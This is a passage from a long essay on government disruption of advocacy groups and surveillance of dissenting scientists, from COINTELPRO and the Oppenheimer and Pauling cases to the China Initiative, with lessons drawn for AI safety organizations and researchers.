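| "White hate" groups, mainly the Ku Klux Klan | 1964–71 | Hardly anyone |
| "Black nationalist" groups | 1967–71 | Martin Luther King's nonviolent organization and most Black student groups |
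| New Left | 1968–71 | Underground newspapers, alternative schools and all of Antioch College |

### How headquarters approved an action

An agent with an idea wrote it up and sent it to headquarters. The program's supervisor recommended for or against it, and the proposal then went up the hierarchy. Nobody below an assistant director could approve it, and some proposals reached Hoover himself.

The supervisors weighed the harm to the target. One said he would ask what the FBI stood to gain from a couple's separation before approving a letter meant to break up their marriage. But their main concern was keeping actions from being traced to the FBI, so agents had to write anonymous letters on shop-bought stationery. The FBI's inspectors checked whether field offices were running the programs efficiently, but not whether the programs were legal. One section chief answered, "No, we never gave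 it a thought," when the committee asked whether anyone had ever discussed the programs' legality.

Field offices proposed 3,247 actions, and headquarters approved 2,370 of them. Of the approved actions, 1,388 targeted the Communist Party and only 45 targeted the Socialist Workers Party. The true total is higher, because the FBI filed much of its campaign against King as an investigation. A later search of field office files found other operations, including 37 actions against supporters of Puerto Rican independence.

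### The weaknesses that agents exploited

A little over a quarter of the approved actions aimed to set members of a group against one another or to turn allies into enemies. The usual method was an anonymous letter, which worked best when it confirmed something the reader already suspected.

In January 1970, the FBI's St. Louis office targeted a woman who was an officer of ACTION, a biracial civil rights group, and a local leader of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Two informants had reported that her husband was asking suspicious questions about her and the Black men in ACTION, but they did not know whether his suspicions were justified. The office proposed sending him a letter confirming them, in the hope that both groups would lose a leader to the "resulting marital tempest." Headquarters approved the plan, and an agent wrote the letter and signed it "A Soul Sister."

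Four months later the St. Louis office reported the couple's separation as a "tangible result." It conceded that the letter was probably not the only cause but thought it had "certainly contributed very strongly." When the Church Committee's staff asked the woman whether ACTION had ever been violent, she recalled that someone had once spat in a communion cup. The office could not have written the letter without informants who passed on gossip about her marriage. The committee saw this as a general danger of collecting too much information, because an agency can use files on a group's private troubles against it.

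Other letters could easily have led to deaths. The Chicago office wrote to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a street gang known for shootings, that the Black Panthers had "a hit out" for him, hoping he would retaliate. Field offices reported that their work had led to at least four assaults, two of them on women.

Snitch-jacketing, or making a loyal member look like an informant, exploited a group's fear of infiltration. In San Diego, a draft counselor happened to be present when one draft resister was arrested and in the same house as another shortly before that man's arrest. The FBI had a real informant remark at a meeting that this seemed "strange," and the counselor's friends ostracized him. In South Carolina, a policeman picked up two student activists for questioning. By arrangement, his radio operator then told him that the head of their antiwar committee had just phoned and wanted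 him to call her back.

An innocent person has no good way to answer a charge of being an informant, and a group that actually has informants can't just dismiss it. The FBI falsely labeled people as informants in all five programs, even against the Panthers, though it believed they had murdered two suspected informants. In February 1971 headquarters rejected one such proposal because the Panthers might kill the target, but it approved two similar ones a month later. The section chief was sure that nobody had died as a result, and when asked whether this was due to luck or planning, he said "it just happened that way."

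Agents also targeted people's livelihoods. They approached employers 84 times, and in Mississippi they talked to the landlords of a man who was organizing Black youth groups. Three of the landlords asked him to move. An employee of the Urban League, a civil rights organization, lost a job because the FBI spoke to a contact at a foundation that funded the League. When the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights group, asked the Episcopal Church to pay for a school, agents wrote to the church posing as local businessmen and accused the group of planning to pocket the money. A similar rumor could seriously damage an AI safety organization today, because a foundation can reject a grant application without giving its reasons.

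The FBI kept a list of friendly journalists and gave them material meant to damage reputations. A Miami television station used such material to make four documentaries. One, about the Nation of Islam, reached roughly 200,000 viewers, and the FBI reported that the number of visitors at the group's weekly meetings fell by half. Some of what viewers learned about the leaders' finances may well have been true, but they did not know that the FBI had supplied it. The manager of a Tampa station also didn't know that the Bureau had supplied the material for one of its films, and the local FBI chief congratulated him on the film after he invited the chief to a preview.

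Tax audits take up a target's time and money. FBI agents obtained the tax returns of an activist professor and had a contact in the Internal Revenue Service arrange an audit, timed to disrupt his planning for protests at the 1968 Democratic convention. The FBI's tips also led to 262 tax investigations of Communist Party officials who had gone underground. These cases are harder to judge because some of the officials had filed under false names or not at all, which tax inspectors would normally want to know.

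Many of the FBI's actions were merely silly. In 1967 a New York underground newspaper advertised for a pilot to drop flowers on the Pentagon. The FBI answered the ad and kept up the pretense until the publisher arrived at the airport with 200 pounds of flowers and found no pilot. Before the 1968 convention, FBI agents in Chicago sent organizers 217 housing offers with false names and addresses, and demonstrators from out of town walked around looking for the addresses.

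### The letter to Martin Luther King

The FBI suspected that King's adviser Stanley Levison was a secret Communist, and in October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King. But the Bureau's summaries of what it knew about Levison contained no evidence of a link to the Communist Party. In April 1964 the FBI's New York office reported that he was not under the party's influence, according to The New York Review of Books.

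By then the FBI was targeting King himself. Officials met in December 1963 to plan how to discredit him, and the next month agents began hiding microphones in his hotel rooms. Today in Civil Liberties History notes that Kennedy had not approved the microphones. In November 1964 Hoover told reporters that King was the "most notorious liar in the country." Days later, as King prepared to collect the Nobel Peace Prize, someone at the FBI mailed him an unsigned letter and a tape recorded in one of the hotel rooms.

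History News Network's *What an Uncensored Letter to M.L.K. Reveals* describes a single typed page, full of misspellings, by someone posing as a disappointed admirer. The writer used the word "evil" six times and described King's alleged affairs. The letter told King, "There is only one thing left for you to do," and gave him 34 days, until Christmas Day, before "your filthy, abnormal fraudulent self is bared to the nation."

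King's wife opened the package in January, after the deadline had passed. King told friends that someone wanted him to kill himself, and he guessed that it was the FBI. His staff read the letter the same way, according to the King Institute's *Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*. The wording is vague enough that the writer may have wanted him only to give up his leadership.

The Church Committee later confirmed King's guess about the FBI. Its investigators found a draft of the letter in the files of William Sullivan, the head of domestic intelligence, who claimed that someone had planted it. Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?* notes that Sullivan blamed Hoover for both the letter and the tape in a 1979 book.

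The letter failed, and King was soon leading the voting rights campaign in Selma, Alabama. But the FBI continued to spread damaging stories about him among donors, church leaders, officials and reporters. The Church Committee concluded that the FBI's campaign against King had "violated the law and fundamental human decency." It also found the strategy odd, because if the FBI feared that Communists were manipulating King, the sensible course was to expose them rather than attack him.

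### The burglary in Media, Pennsylvania

On March 8, 1971, antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took the files, and mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. Some of the papers carried the caption "COINTELPRO," a word that nobody outside the FBI knew. NBC reporter Carl Stern sued for documents that would explain it, and the Justice Department released some of them in the fall of 1973. The Church Committee later examined 110,000 documents in its wider inquiry into the intelligence agencies, according to the U.S. Senate.

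The FBI never caught the burglars, several of whom identified themselves in 2014. Officials responsible for supervising the Bureau had done much less than the burglars to expose it. In the 1950s and 1960s Hoover wrote to several attorneys general and White House aides about disrupting Communists or the Klan, but he left out the most dangerous methods. The committee found no record that any of them asked for details.

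The FBI formally ended the programs on April 27, 1971, "for security reasons," which meant fear of exposure. The same order allowed further actions in exceptional cases. The FBI first told the committee there had been none, then found two. The committee discovered a third, in which the FBI gave friendly newspapers information about a lawyer's politics. Agents would have filed any others among the FBI's ordinary cases, so nobody knows how many there were.

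### How much the FBI achieved

Field offices had to report results, usually every 90 days, and headquarters told them to credit an action with a result whenever they were in doubt. Even so, they reported results for only 527 actions, or 22% of those approved. Agents might have missed slow or hidden effects, such as a donor losing interest, but most of the actions probably achieved very little.

The agents thought the Klan program had worked well and the New Left program had not. They were unsure about the Black nationalist program. George Moore, the section chief who ran it, suggested that the FBI might have given those groups' decline "a nudge."

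Cunningham's *State versus social movement* cites simulations of movement growth in which small changes, such as in the resources of a few key people, drastically altered the outcome. This would explain why the FBI concentrated on leaders and funders. It also means agents could seldom have predicted which action would work, and they harmed many people for no result.

### Why the FBI chose these groups

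The FBI said it was going after threats, and the timing of the later programs fits that explanation fairly well. The Klan program started in the summer of 1964, soon after Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers in Mississippi. The Black nationalist program followed the riots of 1967, and the New Left program followed the student occupation of Columbia University in 1968.

The threat that groups posed explains the choice of targets much less well. The FBI had no evidence that the Socialist Workers Party was involved in espionage or organized violence. The official in charge explained its inclusion by saying that the Bureau did not "discriminate against subversive organizations." Moore could not explain why King's organization was on a list of hate groups and called it "something the section inherited." He knew the Nation of Islam had stayed out of the riots, but he thought its discipline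 gave it the "potential" for trouble.

In *Patterning of Repression*, the sociologist David Cunningham (2003) used the FBI's memos on the New Left from 1968 to 1971 to study how the Bureau's internal routines shaped its actions against groups. He found that headquarters controlled the field offices in a way that ensured action against nationally prominent groups, whatever their local chapters were doing. A group's size, activity and tendency toward violence did not directly determine what the FBI did to it.

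The memos show that from November 1968, headquarters expected certain offices to propose measures against the Panthers every two weeks. That year it also told offices to collect evidence of the New Left's immorality, and it later scolded them for sending too little. Agents whose local activists were peaceful still had to send something. Cunningham and Browning found in *The emergence of worthy targets* that these agents justified action by citing people's personal characteristics, which kept them out of trouble with their superiors. The Boston office, for example, passed on a report that antiwar activists held meetings in the nude and wore the same clothes for weeks. Brzozowski warned of the same pressure from the monthly reports on domestic terrorism that Bondi ordered in 2025.

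The two explanations fit together if perceived threats determined which programs the FBI started, and its routines largely determined which people those programs targeted. Cunningham's evidence about the role of routines is strong but narrow. Agents wrote the memos to win approval, so they may have left out their real motives. The New Left was also the vaguest of the five categories, which gave routine more influence than it would have had with a well-defined target.

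The Klan was a much better-defined target. Cunningham's *Understanding state responses to left- versus right-wing threats* compares the Klan and New Left programs using more than 12,000 pages of memos. He told INDY Week that the FBI wanted to control the Klan's violence but to eliminate the antiwar, socialist and Black power movements. The FBI's Charlotte office even urged Klansmen to join a rival Klan group that informants controlled. The Church Committee likewise found that the Klan program kept mostly to its original targets and used fewer dangerous methods.

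Political bias is an obvious explanation, and the committee did think that agents saw themselves as "guardians of the status quo." But the FBI also had excellent informants in the Klan, so it had less need to guess who was violent. It targeted Klansmen's families too, sending one Klan leader's wife a letter, purportedly from "a God-fearing klanswoman," that said he was committing adultery.

### The end of the Republic of New Africa

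FBI memos show what agents did but much less about how a group experienced it. The political scientist Christian Davenport found unusually good evidence on this for *How Social Movements Die* (2015). He studied the Republic of New Africa, a group founded in Detroit in 1968 that wanted an independent Black nation in five Southern states. His main sources were the files of the Detroit police's political intelligence unit, along with other government records and the group's own documents. Because informers wrote up the group's meetings, he could follow its internal arguments, though he had to allow for the informers' mistakes.

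In March 1969 someone shot and killed a policeman outside a Detroit church where the group had been meeting. Police stormed the building and arrested about 140 people. Members were already divided over leadership and strategy, including whether to stay in Detroit or move to the South, and the group's two leading founders, the brothers Milton and Richard Henry, soon parted ways. Richard's faction moved to Mississippi. In August 1971 police and FBI agents raided its house in Jackson and arrested eleven members. Another officer died in the raid. The original organization had broken up by 1973, though people still use its name.

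Davenport argues that neither the police nor the quarrels alone would explain this. Leaders prepare their members for the repression they expect. If the authorities do something much harsher or quite different, members lose confidence in their leaders and one another, and old disagreements become harder to settle. A study of one group can't show how common this is, and an armed secessionist group is a poor model for a policy institute. Still, the group's members might have coped better if their leaders had prepared them for a wider range of police actions.

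### The sinking of the Rainbow Warrior

A democratic government has gone as far as bombing an advocacy group's ship. In 1985 Greenpeace was preparing to send the *Rainbow Warrior* from New Zealand to protest French nuclear tests in the Pacific. An agent of France's foreign intelligence service had already spent weeks as a volunteer in Greenpeace's Auckland office. On the night of July 10, French divers attached two bombs to the hull. The ship sank in Auckland harbor, and the photographer Fernando Pereira drowned.

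The French government denied responsibility until September, when the press had made denial impossible. The defense minister resigned. New Zealand police had caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter. France paid compensation to New Zealand, Greenpeace and Pereira's family. It kept testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific until 1996, so the bombing did not force it to change policy. But the bombing brought Greenpeace worldwide sympathy and harmed France far more than another protest voyage would have.

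### Tax inquiries, closed accounts and terrorism labels

Today, a government can put pressure on a group's finances and reputation without forging anything. The legal tools in the table have legitimate uses, and officials can use them openly.

| Tool | Possible effect on a group | Can it learn the reason? | Can it fight back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax inquiry | Staff lose months to paperwork, donors worry, and the group may lose its tax exemption | Usually | Yes, by appeal and then in court |
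| Account closure | It can't pay staff or receive donations | Often not | Rarely, so it has to find another bank |
| Terrorism label | Donors, banks and landlords stay away | Often not, if the list is secret | With difficulty, unless it faces charges or a formal designation |

Tax officials can harm advocacy groups without meaning to. Starting in 2010, the Internal Revenue Service set aside applications for tax exemption from groups whose names suggested ties to the conservative Tea Party movement, among others. In 2013, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that some applicants had waited more than three years, and blamed poor management. A second report, in 2017, found that officials had also singled out groups with certain left-wing names.

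Canada's response to a 2022 protest shows how quickly a government can cut off a movement's money. That February, truckers opposed to Covid rules blockaded central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government declared an emergency, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders. The government had good reason to act, because the blockades were doing serious economic damage. But in 2024, long after the protest had ended, a federal judge ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable and that the freezes had violated the constitution.

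Of the three, account closures in the United States are most like an anonymous letter. A bank can generally drop a customer without explanation, and the law forbids it to reveal that it has reported the customer's transactions as suspicious. The group can't tell whether an official privately urged the bank to close the account, the bank's software made a mistake, or a manager disliked the risk.

American law has no procedure for designating a purely domestic group as a terrorist organization, but an informal label can still scare off a cautious bank or donor. Defending Rights & Dissent points to the FBI's former category of "Black Identity Extremists," which many people took to mean supporters of Black Lives Matter. It also reports that Trump's 2026 counterterrorism strategy kept the left-wing categories of extremist and dropped the parallel right-wing ones. In that respect the strategy is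 narrower than COINTELPRO, which also targeted the Klan.

In other respects the comparison with COINTELPRO is unfair to today's officials. FBI agents in the 1960s lied about who they were and wanted to cause harm. A tax inspector may just be doing a job, and a group that receives an official letter can at least contest it, which the woman in St. Louis had no chance to do. No public evidence shows that an agency has used any of these tools to punish an AI safety organization for its views.

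Open pressure can be as harmful as covert pressure. The Church Committee observed that an employer can dismiss an anonymous letter as the work of a crank but will pay attention when an FBI agent calls. The Socialist Workers Party, which was suing the FBI, listed more than 200 incidents involving its members since the end of COINTELPRO and considered them as disruptive as the program itself.

The committee distinguished between reporting violations that agents happen to come across and telling agents to look for them. During COINTELPRO, Moore's section had informants look out for health and licensing violations that the FBI would normally have ignored. Many small nonprofits have made a mistake on some form, so an official who looks for a violation will probably find one.

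## Surveillance of scientists who called for limits on their own field

Governments find it hard to dismiss scientists who call for limits on their own field. When a physicist warns that a bomb is too dangerous to build, officials can't easily say that he doesn't understand it. But the physicist may also know how to build one, so an official who dislikes his opinions can always claim to be worried about secrets. Sometimes the official both dislikes the opinions and worries about the secrets, and even he may not know which matters more to him.

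### Clearances, passports, visas and grants

Governments also have more power over scientists than over most campaigners, because a lot of scientific work needs official permission or public money. Officials can refuse a clearance, passport, visa or grant without the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a prosecutor needs to convict someone of a crime.

| Control | What a refusal costs a scientist | How a scientist can contest it in the US today | AI researchers it could affect |
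|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Access to secret work, and often a job | By appeal within the agency; judges rarely overrule it | Staff on military projects, evaluators who run classified tests |
| Passport | Conferences and colleagues abroad | In court; a 1958 Supreme Court ruling stopped refusals over political beliefs | US citizens, though refusals are now rare |
| Visa | Entry to the country, or the right to stay | Hardly at all from abroad, somewhat better from inside the country | Foreign researchers and students |
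| Federal grant | Money for staff and equipment | Usually by applying again | University labs and some nonprofits |

All four controls have proper uses. A government shouldn't share weapons designs with everyone who asks, and nobody has a right to a grant. But the incentives favor refusal, because an official may lose his career for clearing a spy and few people will hear about a loyal scientist he turned away. The controls also affect people who are never refused, since a physicist who sees a colleague lose his clearance after giving a speech may decide not to give one. By 1950, roughly 10% of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearances, according to the Nuclear Museum.

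### Leo Szilard and the general

The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard was among the first to think of the nuclear chain reaction, and he got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about it. He then joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, where he quarreled with nearly everyone in charge and said openly that he feared what the military would do with the bomb. In October 1942, when it looked as if he might quit, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern him as an enemy alien until the war ended. Wellerstein (2015), in *The plot against Leo Szilard*, reports that Groves never sent it.

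Groves had Army agents follow Szilard instead. Gene Dannen, who has published many documents on Szilard, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that agents also searched Szilard's rooms and monitored his mail and calls without warrants. They learned very little. In June 1943 Groves wrote that the investigation "should be continued despite the barrenness of the results," because one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. That was true, but it is true of anyone who knows a secret, so by that reasoning no investigation could ever clear a suspect.

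In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender on published terms. On July 4, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting two years earlier. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen, 1995) explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if he had let a secret slip. Cherwell answered that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness." Szilard had refused to discuss a question that arose from their earlier work at Oxford.

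Groves told Cherwell that he was collecting facts to prevent "any unjustified action," but the date of his letter suggests that he was looking for a justification. He had some cause for concern, because Szilard knew a great deal and kept bypassing his superiors, though Szilard did so to reach the president rather than a foreign government.

### Edward Condon's four clearances

Edward Condon, another physicist, resigned from the Los Alamos bomb laboratory after six weeks, partly over Groves's security rules. After the war he ran the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. He and Szilard led the scientists' campaign to put atomic energy under civilian control, which Congress did in 1946. Condon also wanted open scientific exchange with the Soviet Union, because he thought other countries would rediscover American secrets anyway.

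On March 1, 1948, the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC) called Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security." The committee didn't accuse him of breaking any law. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) shows that its most serious charge came from an FBI letter, which said that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy. HUAC left out the letter's next sentence, which said there was no evidence that the contacts had anything to do with spying. The committee was about to ask for a record budget, double the previous year's, and the House approved it.

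Condon had better support than most people in his position. Scientific societies and Truman defended him, and both the Commerce Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency he had campaigned for, cleared him that year. But no clearance was final. In 1951, facing another review, he left for a job at Corning Glass Works. The Navy cleared him for a secret project there in June 1954. In October, after The Washington Post reported the clearance, the Navy secretary revoked it, and Vice President Nixon took credit for the revocation while campaigning in Montana.

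By then four boards had cleared Condon. He said at first that he would be pleased to go through a fifth review, but in December he gave up. New York University offered him the chair of its physics department, then withdrew the offer amid rumors that hiring him would cost the university federal money. Washington University in St. Louis finally hired him in 1956. Its chancellor, the physicist Arthur Compton, had himself once struggled to get cleared by the Navy because he had signed too many petitions, according to Wellerstein.

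### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee of scientists that in 1949 advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The FBI had kept a file on him since 1941 because many of his friends were Communists. His conduct in 1943 gave a more specific reason to doubt him. A friend told him of a way to pass information to the Soviets, and Oppenheimer refused, but he reported the conversation late and told Army security officers a story about it that he later admitted was false.

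The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and he asked for a hearing. The FBI tapped his home phone and sent reports on his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, who wanted him removed. The Bureau's Newark office asked whether it should keep listening to privileged conversations, and headquarters told it to continue. The AEC's lawyer could also use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to read. A criminal court would probably have dismissed the case for much less, but the hearing was officially only a clearance review.

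The hearing panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. On June 29, 1954, the AEC's members upheld the result by four to one, citing his character and associations rather than his advice on the bomb. His clearance was due to expire the next day, so Strauss could have kept him away from secrets without a hearing by letting it lapse. Other government scientists learned from the hearing that they might be punished for opposing a weapon.

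In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision to revoke his security clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have kept the clearance.

### Linus Pauling's passport and petition

Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had turned down an invitation to work on the atomic bomb. He had few secrets to protect, and officials put pressure on his research and travel. In 1951 the US Public Health Service refused, on "loyalty grounds," to give him $40,000 for work on blood and proteins. In February 1952 the State Department refused him a passport to speak at a London meeting about his own discoveries. It wrote that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States," according to Oregon State University's *Proteins,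 Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*.

Pauling later told the Academy of Achievement that officials had also complained his anti-Communist statements weren't strong enough. At the time, Soviet chemists were denouncing his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism. Pauling got a limited passport on his fourth try, too late for the meeting. The department turned him down again in 1954 and gave him a passport only after he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

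The pressure may have silenced Pauling for a while. His biographer Tom Hager, in *The Price of Controversy*, says that Pauling largely stopped speaking about politics between 1951 and 1954. Hager isn't sure why, although the silence began around the time Pauling lost his security clearance. It ended when the government turned on Oppenheimer and tested a huge hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The Nobel Prize then gave Pauling money and an audience. A young chemist who had lost a grant and a passport would have had much less reason to speak out again.

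In 1957 Linus Pauling started a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and 11,021 scientists from 49 countries eventually signed it. In 1960 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee ordered him to hand over the letters that had come with the signatures. He had already given the signers' names to the United Nations, so the letters would mainly have shown who had collected signatures for him. He refused because he was convinced the names "would be used for reprisals," according to Time's *He Believes*. He could have gone to jail for contempt of Congress, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960).

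Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the questioning, set out the subcommittee's side in *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960), a letter to a newspaper. He wrote that the senators were investigating whether Communists had helped to organize the petition, not Pauling's views on testing. He argued that a petition is a public act, so nobody who signs one has a right to anonymity. It was fair to ask for the original signatures, since Pauling had filed typed lists that nobody could check. But Dodd also called it "preposterous" to suggest that the subcommittee would punish anyone. Pauling had good reason to fear for less famous people, because he had lost a grant and two trips abroad over his own politics.

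The subcommittee didn't press its demand when Pauling appeared again that October. The following March it accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias," according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). That accusation is hard to reconcile with Dodd's assurance that Pauling's views were not under investigation.

### Klaus Fuchs and the spies nobody noticed

Scientists did give away atomic secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The American physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass also passed on information. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design, probably a year or two sooner than it could have without spies. Any government in this position would have been right to check the people who worked on its weapons.

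The Manhattan Project's security officers handled more than 1,000 inquiries into subversion and over 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. A page of the project's official history, which the Federation also published, credits them with having "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." This was wrong, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Investigators identified him only after American codebreakers read wartime Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950.

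Fuchs was quiet and hardworking, and none of the three spies campaigned against the bomb during the war. A spy has good reason to avoid the attention that a petition attracts, so monitoring Szilard's arguments with his superiors was a poor way to find spies like Fuchs. Looking into Communist ties made more sense, because all three spies had been close to Communist groups, and British intelligence had a report of Fuchs's past on file. But many loyal scientists of that generation had similar ties, so the ties could justify little more than a closer look.

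Some of the wartime surveillance was well aimed. In 1943 a hidden FBI microphone in the home of a Communist organizer in California picked up a visitor passing on information about the bomb project. In the later campaigns against Condon and Pauling, by contrast, the accusers cited political causes, petitions and foreign contacts, all of which were public, and never showed that either man had given away a secret.

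### What happened to the scientists' movement

Veterans of the bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists, which was watched even though it met openly and kept nothing secret. The Navy sent one of its scientists, apparently against his wishes, to join a local chapter in California and report on it. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, read the federation's newsletter and noticed that on several items it "opposed the U.S. Government." He asked whether the attorney general had considered putting the federation on the official list of subversive organizations. The FBI investigated and found no sign that Communists ran the federation, according to the federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI*, and the FBI's file helped to defend the group.

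Wang's 1999 book *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* covers the movement as a whole. The scientists had won civilian control of atomic energy by campaigning in public. As the pressure grew, their organizations turned to private talks with officials about limited goals, such as fairer clearance procedures. Physics World's review of the book, *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, says that this approach seemed to work at first but eventually left the scientists with no significant influence over security policy. Most individual scientists responded by insisting that they were loyal, which implied that investigators were entitled to question their loyalty.

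The movement might have faded anyway. The Soviet bomb and the Korean War made sharing control of atomic energy hopeless in Washington, whatever tactics its supporters chose. But Pauling's petition came after those events, and Hager thinks it significantly affected public opinion before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963. Scientists who spoke publicly could still have some influence, at least if they were willing to accept the personal consequences.

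### Andrei Sakharov

Soviet scientists had no independent court or free press to turn to. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and from the late 1950s he urged his superiors to limit testing. They often ignored him but let him keep his job. In 1968 his essay calling for disarmament and intellectual freedom reached the West, and the authorities removed him from secret work. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, they refused to let him collect it because he knew state secrets, although he had not worked on weapons for seven years.

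In January 1980, after Sakharov condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the police seized him in Moscow and sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He spent almost seven years there without a trial. A policeman sat outside his apartment, KGB agents stole his manuscripts, and doctors force-fed him when he went on hunger strike. Nothing like this happened to the four Americans. Condon could answer HUAC in the newspapers, and Oppenheimer kept running a research institute in Princeton. Still, both governments used a scientist's knowledge of secrets as a reason to restrict him after he began to disagree in public.

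### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop the theft of American technology. The theft was real. In 2021, for example, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine secrets. But the program also reached into universities. By late 2021, prosecutors had indicted about 20 US academics, according to an MIT Technology Review count reported by The Wire China. They formally accused only one of stealing secrets. The others faced charges such as grant fraud or failing to disclose Chinese affiliations, and only four had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

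Agencies that pay for research need to know who else is paying, and some professors hid their ties to other funders. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his. Other prosecutions failed. The FBI arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His lab closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge. A jury convicted Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas, but judges had overturned all of his convictions by 2024.

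Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, ended the program in February 2022, saying it was "not the right approach" (WFDD, 2022). In a speech quoted by WorldECR (2022), he said that putting unrelated cases under one label had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, but he didn't say the perception was accurate.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on what the program did to scientists. It surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, most of whom feared that a mistake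 on a form would make them legally liable. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid grants.

The researchers had no list of all such scientists to draw from, and they ran the survey for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest. They warn that their results may exaggerate the fear, because worried people may have been more likely to answer and some may have given the answers they thought were expected. If frightened scientists were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, a result of 72% would still mean that about 46% of the whole group felt unsafe. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% named government investigations and 65% named anti-Asian hate and violence, so the program was not the only cause.

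Scientists who consider leaving may also decide to stay. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China. The number had been rising for years before 2018 because Chinese universities offered money and prestige, and it then rose faster in most fields. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was among those who left, and he went on to head an AI institute at Peking University. The program was meant to hinder China, but if it pushed out even a few people like him, it helped China instead.

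### AI researchers and company staff

Most AI researchers have never needed a clearance, but more of them will as the companies' models move onto classified networks. A cleared evaluator who finds a military model unsafe can't simply publish the result. If he complains too loudly, the agency can withdraw his clearance without showing that he is wrong. An AI safety organization that accepts classified work would be wise to keep some of its experts off that work so they can still speak from public evidence.

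Researchers on visas face more risk. In March 2025 immigration agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after the State Department revoked her visa. She had co-written a student newspaper article criticizing her university's response to the war in Gaza. She spent six weeks in detention and never faced a criminal charge. Nobody has reported a similar case over AI, but a foreign student thinking of speaking at a PauseAI rally could reasonably worry about one.

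The FBI may also be paying more attention to junior scientists. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, cites a *Science* investigation that found the Bureau's focus had moved from senior professors to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary visas. The site is strongly hostile to the government, so its summary needs checking against the original. Still, the shift would make sense for an agency, which can remove a student from the country without winning a trial like Tao's.

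AI researchers who talk to Chinese colleagues about safety risk the kind of suspicion Condon faced for supporting exchanges with Soviet scientists. Most such conversations are legal, but the rules are hard to follow. In an April 2026 brief, Wagner and Simon point out that the government has created disclosure requirements, funding restrictions and penalties without telling working scientists which collaborations are clearly safe. A cautious university will then discourage nearly all collaborations. This could prevent a joint paper on how to test models for dangerous behavior, even though both governments would benefit from it.

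Employees of AI companies mostly have to worry about their employers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust," saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with "safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), so outsiders can't tell who is right.

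Nothing suggests that the government was involved in the firings, so they shouldn't be counted as state repression. The distinction matters because the First Amendment restrains the government but generally not private employers. A fired researcher can also go to a competitor or a nonprofit, whereas Condon's troubles continued from one job to the next.

State and employer pressure can still reinforce each other. New York University dropped Condon, apparently because it feared losing federal money, and Caltech looked into dismissing Pauling after trustees complained about his politics. Today, immigration law gives employers extra power over foreign staff. Someone on the common H-1B work visa who loses a job usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. An engineer on that visa whose manager objects to what he told an outside evaluator therefore risks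 losing his right to stay in the country as well as his salary.

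## What courts, inquiries and record requests can stop

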